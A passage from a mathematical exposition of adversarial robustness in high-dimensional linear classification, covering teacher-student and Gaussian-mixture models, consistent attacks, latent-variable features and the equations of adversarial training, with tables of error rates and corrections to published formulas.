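The last row shows the teacher itself. It never mislabels an unperturbed input, but its adversarial error is 38.3% because some attacks move an input across the teacher's own boundary, and the original label still counts as correct under the definition. More data therefore cannot remove this error. Tanner and colleagues show that the adversarial error always tends to a constant as α grows, and that this constant is zero only if the label noise and the budget are both zero.

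In the mixture with r = 2, where far fewer inputs lie near the boundary, a classifier that points exactly along μ has an adversarial error of only 6.7% at the same budget.

Splitting the adversarial error in another way explains why it barely changes between cosines of 0.9 and 1:

adversarial error = (2Φ(h) − 1) + ∫ₕ^∞ 2φ(t) Φ( −tc/√(1 − c²) ) dt.

The first term counts all inputs within the attacker's reach, whether or not the student classifies them correctly. The second counts mistakes on inputs beyond that reach. At h = 0.5, the first term is 38.3% for every student. At a cosine of 0.9, the second is only 2.3%, because most of the student's mistakes are close to its boundary, where the attacker would have succeeded anyway. Raising the cosine from 0.9 to 1 therefore lowers clean error by 14.4 percentage points but adversarial error by only 2.3.

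### When accuracy and robustness conflict

The table shows the clean error falling and the boundary error rising as the student aligns with the teacher. Tanner and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which training that reduces one error increases the other. The boundary error rises because an attack can only spoil predictions that were already correct, and a better student has more of those near its boundary.

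This alone is no reason to prefer a worse student. In the second way of splitting the adversarial error, the cosine c appears only in the integral, which shrinks as c increases, so better alignment always lowers the total for a fixed reach. With standard Gaussian inputs and ℓ2 attacks, the reach is ε for every w, so the student with the lowest clean error also has the lowest adversarial error.

A real conflict arises only if the reach depends on the direction of w. An example is again the block feature model with two equal blocks of variances 5 and 0.2, this time with noiseless labels and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The teacher's weights have a reach of 0.31 and an adversarial error of 24.4%. A student that keeps the teacher's weights on the high-variance block and sets the others to zero has a clean error of 6.3% instead of 0, but its reach drops to 0.22 and its boundary error to 12.4%, so its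 adversarial error is only 18.7%. The low-variance block contributed little to the score but gave the attacker as much leverage per unit of weight as the other block.

Tanner and colleagues compared the theory with simulations at d = 1,000, for features with high and low usefulness and robustness, and report good agreement. In these experiments, usefulness mainly determines where the clean error settles for large α, and robustness mainly determines the level of the boundary error.

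### The best possible robust classifier

For two Gaussian classes, one can also calculate the lowest adversarial error that any classifier could reach when μ and Σ are known. Bhagoji and colleagues did this for balanced classes and any symmetric convex set of perturbations, which includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) restated the solution in closed form in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*.

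The argument has two halves. First, suppose the attacker picks one vector v within the budget, subtracts it from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. The classifier then receives an ordinary Gaussian mixture with centres ±(μ − v). No classifier, linear or not, can have a lower error on this mixture than

Φ( −√((μ − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − v)) ).

The attacker's best choice of v brings the two centres as close together as the budget allows, with distance measured relative to the noise.

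The second half shows that a linear classifier reaches this bound. Let w = Σ⁻¹(μ − v) for the best v. Because v is the best choice, it also maximizes w·v among the allowed shifts, so w·v = ε‖w‖∗. The accuracy of w under attack, Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖∗)/√(wᵀΣw)), then equals the upper bound from the first half. Tailoring the perturbation to each input therefore gives an attacker no advantage over shifting each class as a whole.

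With an ℓ2 attacker and standard Gaussian noise, the best v points along μ. The attack reduces the separation from r to r − ε, so the best accuracy is Φ(r − ε). At r = 2, this accuracy compares with that of the averaging rule as follows.

| ℓ2 budget | Averaging rule, α = 1 | Best possible if μ is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 78.5% | 84.1% |

The best weights point along μ at every attack budget, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict here. A trained classifier does worse than these weights only because it has to estimate μ, which is also true without an attack. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the lowest error that any learning rule can reach from n examples when μ has a Gaussian distribution. In the proportional limit, this error equals the averaging rule's error under attack, so no training method can do better.

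The gap widens with the budget because the attack moves more inputs to where a small error in w changes the outcome. Dan and colleagues found the same effect when examples far outnumber dimensions. They estimate μ and Σ from the data, compute the best v for these estimates, and prove that the resulting classifier's excess error is at most of order Re^(−R²/8) · d/n, where R is twice the separation that remains after the attack. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no method improves substantially on this rate. For standard noise and ℓ2 attacks, the exponential factor is e^(−(r−ε)²/2), which grows with ε until the centres meet.

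Under ℓ∞ attacks, the best classifier does change with the budget ε. The attacker can cancel every entry of μ smaller than ε and reduce the others by ε. The best weights are the entries of μ after this operation, which is called soft thresholding. Bhagoji and colleagues observe that the cancelled entries help classification only when there is no attack. They attribute this to the mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the shape of the noise.

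The loss of clean accuracy can be small. Suppose r = 2, μ has Gaussian-like entries, and ε = 1/√d. Soft thresholding then removes 38% of the weights. Compared with weights along μ, it lowers clean accuracy from 97.7% to 97.2% and raises accuracy under attack from 88.5% to 90.2%. If all entries of μ have the same size, thresholding shrinks them equally, so the direction of the weights and both accuracies stay the same.

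In an extreme example from Dan and colleagues, two mixtures both have r = 6 and hence a clean error of about one in a billion. In the first, all entries of μ equal 6/√d, and an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d brings the two centres together, so no classifier can do better than chance. In the second, μ has a single nonzero entry, and the same attack is almost harmless in high dimensions. Near-perfect clean accuracy is therefore not evidence of robustness, even for the best classifier.

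Unequal class sizes create a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy even for ℓ2 attacks. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) prove that the best robust classifier is still linear and that its boundary lies closer to the smaller class than the best clean boundary does. For weights of length 1 along μ and a share p of class +1, the best bias added to w·x is log(p/(1 − p))/(2(r − ε)). This bias grows in magnitude with ε because the attack brings the class centres closer together, which makes the class shares matter more.

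With p = 0.2, r = 2 and ε = 1, the bias doubles from −0.35 to −0.69. The clean error rises from 1.7% to 2.2%, and the adversarial error falls from 12.3% to 11.2%. More data or computation cannot remove this conflict, because each classifier is already optimal for its own criterion. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* proves a related result for trained models, showing that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy in some of its mixtures even with unlimited data.

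Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) go further and call such a trade-off fundamental for binary classification in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*. They study scalar inputs and measure sensitivity by how fast accuracy changes with the parameters of the two class distributions. Their theorem assumes that accuracy is most sensitive to exactly one parameter. Balanced Gaussian classes with equal variance violate this assumption because, by symmetry, accuracy is equally sensitive to both class means. The theorem is therefore compatible with there being no trade-off in the balanced ℓ2 case.

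With three classes, the best robust classifier can change abruptly, which never happens with two. Dobriban and colleagues consider three classes on a line, centred at −μ, 0 and μ, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. Without an attack, the best classifier assigns an interval around zero to the middle class. Under attack, it can be better never to predict the middle class, because the attack can then push points across only one boundary instead of two. A small change in the attack budget or the class shares can switch the optimum from one arrangement to the other.

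## Counting only attacks that leave the true label unchanged

The teacher's adversarial error of 38.3% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 comes entirely from perturbations that change the true label. Tanner and colleagues use the standard measure, which would count the answer "9" as a mistake even if someone had altered a picture of a 4 until it really was a 9.

In their 2026 paper on consistent attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues define a measure that leaves out attacks that change the true label. A consistent attack is a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer but leaves the teacher's score w⋆·x/√d unchanged.

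### Which inputs have a consistent attack

A consistent attack δ has to stay within the budget, satisfy w⋆·δ = 0, and push the student's score past zero. For ℓ2 attacks, it helps to split the student's weights into a part along the teacher and a part perpendicular to it:

w = (m/ρ)w⋆ + w⊥.

Since w⋆·δ = 0, the first part contributes nothing to w·δ, so w·δ = w⊥·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε‖w⊥‖₂ in size. The perturbation of length ε along w⊥, with its sign opposite to that of w·x, reaches this maximum and is itself perpendicular to w⋆. A consistent attack on x therefore exists exactly when

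|w·x| < ε‖w⊥‖₂.

The argument concerns one input at a time, so it holds for any distribution of inputs.

For other norms, subtracting any multiple μw⋆ from w still leaves w·δ unchanged. Each μ gives an upper bound ε‖w − μw⋆‖∗ on the change, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm, and convex duality shows that the attacker can reach the smallest of these bounds. The μ that gives the smallest bound need not make w − μw⋆ perpendicular to w⋆. For example, with w = (1, 1), w⋆ = (2, 1) and an ℓ∞ attack, every consistent perturbation is a multiple of (1, −2). The largest one allowed, (ε/2, −ε), changes w·x by 0.5ε, whereas the dual norm of w⊥ would overestimate the change as 0.6ε.

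With standard Gaussian inputs, the squared penalty and no adversarial training, w⊥ is the noise in the trained weights, so consistent attacks exploit only what the classifier learned from chance features of its training set.

Let c = m/√(ρq) be the cosine between student and teacher. Because ‖w⊥‖₂²/d = q − m²/ρ, the attacker's reach shrinks from ε to ε√(1 − c²). The share of Gaussian inputs with a consistent attack is therefore 2Φ(ε√(1 − c²)) − 1. For c = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, this share is 17.3%, compared with 38.3% for unrestricted attacks.

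When the inputs have unequal variances, a student's vulnerability also depends on which directions its misaligned weights lie in. Vilucchio and colleagues consider a power-law spectrum with the teacher along the direction of largest variance, and compare students at the same angle to the teacher. A student whose misaligned weights lie in low-variance directions is more vulnerable, as in the block feature model. In their formula with β = 1.5 and d = 1,000, moving the misaligned weights from the ten directions of next-largest variance to the remaining 989 increases the reach by 14% at a cosine of 0.5, and more than threefold at a cosine of 0.1.

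### The two consistent errors

The consistent boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but a consistent attack could make it wrong. Adding the clean error gives the consistent robust error. In terms of the margin ys,

consistent robust error = P(ys < D), consistent boundary error = P(0 < ys < D), with D = ε√(q − m²/ρ).

For a teacher with ρ = 1, the only change from the standard ℓ2 formulas is that √(q − m²) replaces √q. For ℓ∞ attacks on Gaussian-looking weights, both square roots are multiplied by √(2/π), with the budget in units of 1/√d. In the teacher-student model without label noise,

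consistent boundary error = ∫₀^(ε√(1−c²)) 2φ(t) Φ( tc/√(1 − c²) ) dt.

Label noise lowers the cosine inside Φ, as it does for the standard boundary error. The upper limit still uses the noiseless cosine, because the constraint on the attack depends on the teacher's score, not the noisy label.

A consistent attack thus does exactly as much damage as an unrestricted attack with the smaller budget ε√(1 − c²). At a cosine of 0.9, a budget of 0.5 is equivalent to an unrestricted budget of 0.218. This lowers the boundary error from 26.3% to 10.1%. Adding the clean error of 14.4% gives a consistent robust error of 24.5% instead of 40.6%. The share of inputs with a consistent attack was larger than 10.1% because it included the 7.1% of inputs for which the attack would correct a wrong answer.

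Anyone implementing the formulas should use the final version of the paper. The integrals in the August 2025 preprint shift the score in the same direction for both labels, which would give 15.9% in this example. The final version shifts every score towards the wrong side of the boundary.

### Why more data never removes these attacks completely

If the teacher's weights can be any real numbers, a finite number of examples per dimension leaves many weight vectors that fit every training label. No training method can identify the teacher among them, so c stays below 1 and some inputs always have a consistent attack. Discrete weights are an exception. If every weight is known to be +1 or −1, the student can recover the teacher exactly from about 1.25 examples per dimension, which makes w⊥ zero.

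With continuous weights, the consistent robust error does tend to zero as α grows, at the same rate as the clean error. For a well-aligned student and noiseless labels, the integral gives

consistent robust error ≈ √(2π) (εΦ(ε) + φ(ε)) × clean error.

The factor is 1.75 at a budget of 0.5 and 2.72 at a budget of 1. With 100 examples per dimension and a budget of 0.5, the max-margin classifier has a clean error of about 0.5% and a consistent robust error of about 0.9%, but a standard adversarial error near 38%. Vilucchio and colleagues find the same pattern for adversarially trained classifiers under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, using the values of m and q from the equations they derived in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. All the errors fall as α grows, and the consistent robust error falls faster than the standard adversarial error.

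This assumes the budget stays fixed as the dimension grows. If the budget is instead a fixed fraction of the input's length, even a slight misalignment matters more in higher dimensions. Suppose the cosine is 0.99 and the attacker may change an input by 5% of its length. Then about 16% of inputs have a consistent attack at d = 784, and more than 99% do at d = 150,528, the size of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

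### Fixing the score or only the label

Keeping the teacher's score fixed is stricter than keeping the label fixed, as Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could move an input closer to the teacher's boundary without crossing it, which would change the score but not the true label. Their measure excludes such attacks, so it is a lower bound on the error from all label-preserving attacks.

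For ℓ2 attacks and noiseless labels, plane geometry shows how far apart the two are. Project the inputs onto the plane that contains w and w⋆. The inputs of one class that the student mislabels fill a wedge between the two decision boundaries. A label-preserving attack succeeds if the input lies in this wedge, or lies on the same side of the teacher's boundary and within ε of the wedge. If E is the clean error, and the student's cosine with the teacher is at least 0 and below 1, this gives

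label-preserving error = E + (Φ(ε) − ½) + (½ − E)(1 − e^(−ε²/2)).

The second term counts inputs in a strip along the student's boundary, and the third counts inputs whose nearest point on the wedge is the tip. At a budget of 0.5, the measures compare as follows.

| Cosine | Clean error | Teacher's score fixed | True label fixed | Any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
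| 0.5 | 33.3% | 51.7% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 7.9% | 29.0% | 38.3% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.3% |

For a good student the lower bound is far from tight. As the cosine approaches 1, the error with a fixed label tends to 25.0%, and it drops to zero only when student and teacher coincide. An attacker can push an input up to the teacher's boundary and then sideways into the wedge, however thin the wedge is. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly notes that if a linear classifier and a linear true rule point in clearly different directions, adversarial examples exist even when the classifier's margin is larger than the true rule's.

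Which measure is better depends on whether attacks that produce borderline inputs should count. The additional attacks counted by the label-preserving measure bring an input closer to the other class, so a person might also hesitate over the result. Requiring a fixed score excludes these attacks because the input must remain as clear a case as before. This requirement is also more natural when labels are noisy, since it keeps the probability of each label unchanged.

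### More features than hidden variables

So far, the student and the teacher have used the same inputs. In the latent-variable model, the label depends on d hidden variables z, but the classifier receives p noisy features computed from them. Hastie, Montanari, Rosset and Tibshirani introduced the model for regression in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) and connected it to random features models, two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial values. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (2025) compares the model to image recognition, where a label depends on a few underlying properties of the scene while the network receives many pixels with sensor noise.

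Vilucchio and colleagues solve a version in which, after rescaling to entries of order one, the label is the sign of w⋆·z/√d. For p ≥ d, the first d features are √(p/d)·zᵢ + uᵢ and the other p − d are pure noise uᵢ, where all zᵢ and uᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. Up to a rotation, this is equivalent to measuring each hidden variable p/d times with fresh noise. For p < d, the features are zᵢ + uᵢ for the first p hidden variables, and the rest are unobserved. The attacker perturbs z, for example by altering the scene rather than the pixels, and must keep w⋆·z fixed.

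The variance of the student's score is now q = q_z + q_u, where q_z comes from the hidden variables and q_u from the noise. For ρ = 1, the worst consistent ℓ2 attack lowers the margin by ε√(q_z − m²). Noise spreads the scores without helping the attacker, so large weights on pure-noise features make a classifier harder to attack in this way, but also less accurate.

The averaging rule, which is the limit of strong regularisation, shows what happens as p grows. For p ≥ d, write γ = d/p. The cosine between the student's score and the teacher's is now m/√q, and a short calculation gives

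m²/q = (2/π) / ( (1 + γ)·2/π + (1 + 3γ)/α ),

consistent reach = ε / √( 2α/π + (1 + 3γ)/(1 + γ) ).

As p grows, repeated measurements reveal the hidden variables more precisely, which lowers the clean error. The reach also increases. The longer reach and the larger number of correct predictions both raise the consistent boundary error. The table gives the errors for α = 2 and a budget of 0.5.

| p/d | Clean error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Standard adversarial error |
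|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.9% | 13.0% | 52.9% | 54.4% |
| 1 | 35.5% | 11.5% | 46.9% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 44.3% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 28.8% | 13.1% | 42.0% | 47.9% |
| very large | 23.1% | 14.9% | 38.0% | 46.3% |

Above p = d, the boundary error rises, but the consistent robust error falls because the gain in clean accuracy is larger than the added vulnerability. Vilucchio and colleagues find the same two trends for classifiers with optimally tuned adversarial training, while the standard adversarial error stays roughly constant. They suggest this might explain why experiments disagree about whether larger networks are more robust. Larger models would appear more vulnerable in a study that attacks only correctly classified inputs, but could appear better in one that counts all errors.

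The trends do not hold everywhere. Below p = d, the boundary error of the averaging rule falls as p grows. The student has no access to some hidden variables, so its weights cannot line up with the teacher's, and each additional feature reduces this mismatch. The effect of p also depends on the budget. As p goes from d to very large values at α = 2, the consistent robust error falls from 58.6% to 54.5% at a budget of 1 but rises from 79.0% to 82.1% at a budget of 2. For trained classifiers, Vilucchio and colleagues observe that the error curves for different numbers of features cross as α changes, so no single p is best for every amount of data.

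They checked the calculations against ten simulated data sets at d = 500, with n and p scaled to match. A variant with a random feature matrix and no added noise behaved similarly at d = 1,024. They also trained two-layer networks on data from the latent-variable model with d = 1,000 and two, three or four examples per hidden variable. The attack searched for the worst perturbation in 50 gradient steps from each of five starting points, restoring the constraint w⋆·δ = 0 after every step. As p increased, the consistent boundary error again rose and the consistent robust error fell. The standard error also rose.

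Vilucchio and colleagues also make the doubtful claim that both trends reverse when p becomes extremely large at fixed α. The consistent robust error would then rise towards Φ(ε) and the boundary error would fall towards Φ(ε) − ½. At a budget of 0.5, these limits are 69.1% and 19.1%, the values for a student that has learned nothing. The simulations cover a limited range of p and do not test the claim.

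The definition of the model suggests the opposite. As p grows, the noise vectors of different examples become nearly perpendicular, so noise no longer makes unrelated examples look alike. The classifier then behaves like one trained directly on the hidden variables with some extra regularisation. For unregularised least squares at α = 2, the limit is the earlier test case with λ = 1, which has a clean error of 18.8%, not 50%. A missing factor of √(p/d) in the published equation for m would explain the discrepancy. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also finds no such reversal in ridge regression on the latent-variable model. The test error there spikes where p equals n and is lowest when p is much larger than n.

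## Predicting what adversarial training achieves

The classifiers attacked so far were trained without accounting for attacks. Adversarial training instead minimizes the loss on each training example under its worst allowed perturbation. The resulting errors follow from the same kind of equations as before, with one more order parameter.

### From a worst-case loss to a shifted margin

The artificial attacker used in training has a budget εₜ, which may differ from the real attacker's budget ε. In the block feature model, the constants Δᵢ set how far it may push each input. It can then lower the margin ys of any example by exactly εₜ√B, where B is the average of Δᵢwᵢ². For the logistic and hinge losses, written as functions ℓ of the margin, the training objective is therefore

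Σ ℓ(yᵢsᵢ − εₜ√B) + λ‖w‖²/2.

The objective no longer includes a search for the worst perturbation, and it is still convex. Under the hinge loss, an example now stops contributing to the gradient only when its margin exceeds 1 + εₜ√B. This threshold grows with the size of the weights, so scaling them up lowers the loss less than it does in ordinary training.

The shift depends on w, so the earlier equations do not apply directly to the shifted loss as they would if the shift were constant. The derivation therefore treats B as a separate variable and enforces its definition with a Lagrange multiplier B̂, which adds B̂ΣΔᵢwᵢ²/2 to the regularisation. Tanner and colleagues write P and P̂ for B and B̂, but here P is the proximal operator. They prove the resulting equations with a message-passing algorithm that updates B and B̂ in every round.

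For standard Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and Δ = 1, the proximal operator is

P(y, ω) = argminₛ { ℓ(ys − εₜ√B) + (s − ω)²/(2V) },

and the pull is f = (P − ω)/V, as before. The equations for the weights become

V = 1/(λ + V̂ + B̂),

m = ρm̂/(λ + V̂ + B̂),

q = (ρm̂² + q̂)/(λ + V̂ + B̂)²,

B = q.

The equations for the examples are

V̂ = −α E[∂f/∂ω],

q̂ = α E[f²],

m̂ = (α E[s⋆f] + mV̂)/ρ,

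B̂ = αεₜ E[yf]/√B.

Every pull is towards the correct label, so B̂ is positive and acts as additional regularisation. The solution gives the values of m and q to use in the earlier error formulas.

For inputs with covariance eigenvalues κ and teacher components θ, every denominator becomes λ + V̂κ + B̂Δ, and

B = ⟨Δ(m̂²κ²θ² + q̂κ)/(λ + V̂κ + B̂Δ)²⟩.

Replacing the leading Δ by Υ gives A, which determines the real attacker's reach. In the main text of Tanner and colleagues' paper, the noise term of B mistakenly contains q̂κ² instead of q̂κ, but the appendix has the correct power. Vilucchio and colleagues repeat the mistake in their 2024 paper on regularisation. Setting Δ = 1 confirms that q̂κ is correct, because each direction's contribution to q must then be κ times its contribution to B. Tanner and colleagues' main text also gives B̂ a minus sign, which the appendix corrects, and both the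 main text and the appendix contain a factor of ½ that doesn't fit the denominators.

A numerical solution should also satisfy

λ‖w‖²/d = α E[yf(yP − εₜ√B)],

because at the minimum a slight rescaling of all the weights leaves the objective unchanged. A wrong sign or factor in B̂ breaks this equality.

### Gaussian mixtures

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) and Taheri and colleagues derived exact accuracies for adversarial training on Gaussian mixtures. For balanced classes with standard Gaussian noise and ℓ2 attacks, no training method beats the averaging rule, so adversarial training can only bring a classifier closer to it.

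With negligible λ, a small training budget εₜ has no effect, and adversarial training returns the ordinary max-margin classifier. Suppose some weight vector classifies every training example correctly even under attack, which means that all margins, divided by √q, exceed εₜ. The weights then grow without limit, and the examples with the smallest margins determine their direction. Subtracting the same εₜ from every margin does not change which direction maximizes the smallest margin. Setting κ = εₜ in the earlier condition for a margin κ gives the sample ratio up to which this happens. For r = 2 the results are as follows.

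| Training budget εₜ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest α at which the data are separable under attack | 20.7 | 6.0 | 2.1 |

At the other extreme, a large budget εₜ makes the weights collapse to zero. With the logistic loss, moving the weights away from zero lowers the objective only if the average of yᵢxᵢ is longer than εₜ. The length of this average tends to √(r² + 1/α). When εₜ is just below that length, the weights are tiny and point along the average, so the classifier is equivalent to the averaging rule.

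For r = 2 and α = 1, the max-margin classifier has a margin of 1.42, and the weights collapse at a budget of 2.24. With negligible λ, training at any budget up to 1.42 gives accuracies of 93.0% on clean data and 68.4% against attacks with a budget of 1. As the training budget approaches 2.24, these accuracies rise to 96.3% and 78.5%. In this example, adversarial training at the expected attack budget gives no improvement over training without it, but doubling that budget improves both accuracies. A large λ without adversarial training would work just as well.

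### One kind of feature

In a teacher-student model with a single block of features, the attacker's reach is the same for every weight vector, so adversarial training can help only by improving the student's alignment with the teacher. With enough data, any sensible training method achieves good alignment. Tanner and colleagues prove that, for fixed budgets and large α, the adversarial errors from training with and without attacks differ by at most a constant times 1/α. They state the same bound for the clean error. In their simulations with logistic loss and slightly noisy labels, the curves for different training budgets also move closer together as α grows.

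The clean-error bound needs label noise, which their statement omits. With a noiseless teacher, the max-margin classifier's clean error falls as 0.5/α. Adversarial training at a fixed budget makes it fall only as 1/√α, because the perturbed examples near the teacher's boundary act like mislabelled ones. For the hinge loss with negligible λ, a large-α expansion of the equations gives a clean error of about 0.224/√α at a training budget of 0.2. With 100 examples per dimension, this is 2.2%, compared with 0.5% for ordinary training. Both classifiers have an adversarial error of 15.9% against attacks with the same budget, so adversarial training reduces clean accuracy here without improving robustness.

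### Several kinds of features

When features differ in variance, the effect of adversarial training persists with unlimited data. As α grows at fixed λ, the noise in the weights vanishes, and their component along each direction becomes proportional to

κθ/(κ + bΔ), with b = B̂/V̂.

Both B̂ and V̂ grow in proportion to α, so b tends to a constant. This factor shrinks all the weights equally when there is a single block, which leaves the classifier unchanged, but with several blocks it shrinks the weights on the vulnerable low-variance features most.

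The earlier example with two equal blocks of variances 5 and 0.2 shows the size of the effect. The labels are noiseless, the loss is the hinge loss with negligible λ, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5 for both training and attack. Under a uniform defence, b is about 0.6, and the student's weight on the low-variance block relative to the high-variance block is only 28% of the teacher's. The table compares the uniform defence with defences that have the same average Δ but protect one block twice as strongly as the other.

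| Defence | Clean error | Boundary error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| more on the high-variance block | 3.8% | 15.1% | 19.0% |
| uniform | 4.5% | 14.1% | 18.6% |
| more on the low-variance block | 4.9% | 13.5% | 18.4% |

Most of the benefit comes from defending at all, and how the defence is distributed matters much less. The adversarial error in the last row and the lowest adversarial error achieved by any relative weighting of the two blocks are both about 18.4%.

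Tanner and colleagues compared the same three defences for these two variances, using the logistic loss, label noise and a budget of 0.2. For large α, protecting the low-variance block more strongly raised the clean error and lowered the boundary error, but did not always reduce their sum. They recommend the uniform defence because it already affects the vulnerable features most. Their experiments with a power-law spectrum showed a similar trade-off for large α.

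They also prove a result for small shifts of protection between two blocks, but the printed version reverses the direction. According to the printed statement, moving protection to the high-variance block raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error. The formulas in the appendix, their simulations and the table above all show the opposite. The correction matters for weak attacks because, if the real attacker's budget is small enough, nearly all errors are clean errors, and moving protection towards the low-variance block increases the total.

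For deep networks, practitioners often replace the search for the worst perturbation with a single gradient step. In a single-layer classifier with a uniform defence, this step finds the worst perturbation. With unequal Δ it doesn't, but Tanner and colleagues found that the single step and the full search give qualitatively similar curves.

### Directions that cost nothing to defend

Whether a defence reduces accuracy depends on how the attacked directions align with the teacher. Suppose the attacker can move inputs only along one vector v, so that the damage depends on (w·v)². This vector has a component along the teacher and a component u perpendicular to it. With isotropic inputs, the student's weight along u is only noise, so penalising (w·u)² can improve clean accuracy.

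A direction with θ = 0 contributes only the noise term, which a large B̂Δ in the denominator suppresses. Along the teacher direction, the same denominator also shrinks the signal, so defending that direction moves the student away from the teacher. This causes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Tanner and colleagues tested this at α = 100 with a defence that matched the attack. When the attack concentrated on directions orthogonal to the teacher on average, a sufficiently large training budget reduced the boundary error to zero, so the adversarial error equalled the clean error. When the main direction of attack was aligned with the teacher, the adversarial error was lowest at one particular training budget, which in practice would have to be chosen by cross-validation.

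Consistent attacks are therefore of the harmless kind. An ordinary ℓ2 attack on isotropic data, however, can perturb inputs along the teacher's direction whatever the defence.

### How it differs from ridge regularisation

The term B̂ enters the equations in the same place as λ, so adversarial training resembles a ridge penalty with an automatically chosen strength, but it differs from one in three ways.

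A ridge penalty with fixed λ loses influence as the training set grows, because the loss is a sum over n examples and the penalty isn't. B̂, however, grows with n. To imitate B̂ with a ridge penalty, one would have to increase λ in proportion to n and choose a separate λ for each block.

The shift also changes the pulls. When V = 1, an example with label +1 that scores 1.2 before joining the training set exerts no pull under the ordinary hinge loss. A shift of 0.5 makes it pull until its score reaches 1.5. This is why Tanner and colleagues found that the clean error on isotropic data still depended on the training budget when they chose the best λ for every budget and sample ratio.

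The penalty has a different shape as well. To first order in the budget,

Σ ℓ(yᵢsᵢ − εₜ√B) ≈ Σ ℓ(yᵢsᵢ) + εₜ√B Σ |ℓ′(yᵢsᵢ)|.

The additional term is proportional to the length of w instead of its square, and its strength depends on how strongly the examples influence w. A ridge penalty never shrinks useful weights to exactly zero, because the squared length is flat there. The length has a kink at zero, which explains why the weights collapse at a finite budget in the mixture. Tanner and colleagues derived an approximation for the logistic loss that contains both the length and its square. Training with this explicit penalty reproduced the qualitative behaviour of the adversarial problem but was numerically less stable.

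### Matching the penalty to the attack

Adversarial training does not determine which penalty on the weights to use. An attack lowers the margin in proportion to the dual norm of w, so penalising that norm is a natural choice. Vilucchio and colleagues solve the equations for ℓp attacks combined with penalties of the form λΣ|wᵢ|^k, assuming isotropic Gaussian inputs and independent teacher weights.

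The equations for the examples keep their form. Each trained weight now behaves like the solution of a one-dimensional problem,

minimise over w: V̂w²/2 − γw + B̂|w|^p′ + λ|w|^k,

where γ = m̂w⋆ᵢ + √q̂ gᵢ combines signal and noise as before, and p′ is the exponent of the dual norm. The published formula for B̂ contains a factor p′ where differentiation gives 1/p′. The two agree only for ℓ∞ attacks, for which p′ = 1.

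Under ℓ∞ attacks, the term B̂|w| sets every weight with |γ| ≤ B̂ to zero, even if the explicit penalty is the squared norm. The best possible robust classifier for a Gaussian mixture also applies soft thresholding, but to the true mean μ instead of a noisy estimate.

Vilucchio and colleagues compared penalties under ℓ∞ attacks, choosing the best λ for each. The ℓ1 penalty, the dual choice, beat the squared norm when the budget was large and the sample ratio α was small. The advantage came from the boundary error, which went to zero for small α only with the ℓ1 penalty. Sparsity explains this, since an ℓ1-penalised classifier needs at most n nonzero weights out of d. For k nonzero weights, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is at most √k, so with the budget ε in units of 1/√d, the attacker's reach is at most ε√α. For dense Gaussian-looking weights, the reach is 0.80ε at any α.

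This advantage is largest as α goes to zero, where the classifier is least useful because its clean error tends to 50% for every penalty. In this limit, the adversarial error at ε = 0.2 tends to 50% with the ℓ1 penalty and about 56% with the squared norm.

Vilucchio and colleagues expect the squared norm to be best for their Gaussian data when there are no attacks. At α = 1, the exponent k that gave the lowest adversarial error moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack budget grew. For attacks that treat features unequally, penalising the corresponding dual norm also gave the lowest adversarial error, and its advantage grew with the budget. Simulations at d = 1,000 agreed with the predictions.

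They also derive a worst-case bound consistent with this result. It bounds the gap between training and test error under attack by the sum of two terms, one proportional to the product of the attack budget and the largest dual norm the penalty allows. The bound holds for any input distribution but is too loose to predict where one penalty starts to outperform another.

### Training by stochastic gradient descent

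These results all describe the minimiser of the training objective. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) follows the weights during training. Its algorithm, streaming stochastic gradient descent, draws a fresh example at every step, applies the worst-case perturbation to it and moves the weights against the gradient with step size γ/d. Because no example is reused, the theory describes convergence to the best weights for the whole distribution and does not cover overfitting to a fixed training set.

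The inputs come from one or two Gaussian classes whose covariances share their eigenvectors. The framework includes logistic regression, but most of the explicit results concern least squares with a single class centred at zero and real-valued labels y = s⋆ + τξ. The worst perturbation adds ε‖w‖/√d to the absolute error |y − s|. With R as the ordinary risk, half the mean squared error, the adversarial risk for isotropic inputs is

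R_adv = R + cε√(2Rq) + ε²q/2, with c = √(2/π).

After k steps, let t = k/d, which is the number of examples per dimension seen so far. In this isotropic case, Sabelli's equations reduce to

dm/dt = γ[g₁(ρ − m) − g₂m],

dq/dt = 2γ[g₁(m − q) − g₂q] + 2γ²R_adv,

where R = (ρ + τ² − 2m + q)/2, g₁ = 1 + cεu and g₂ = ε² + cε/u. Everything specific to the attack depends on the ratio u = √(q/(2R)), which compares the length of the weights with the typical prediction error. The term containing γ² comes from the randomness of individual examples. For a general covariance there is one such set of equations for each eigenvector, coupled through u.

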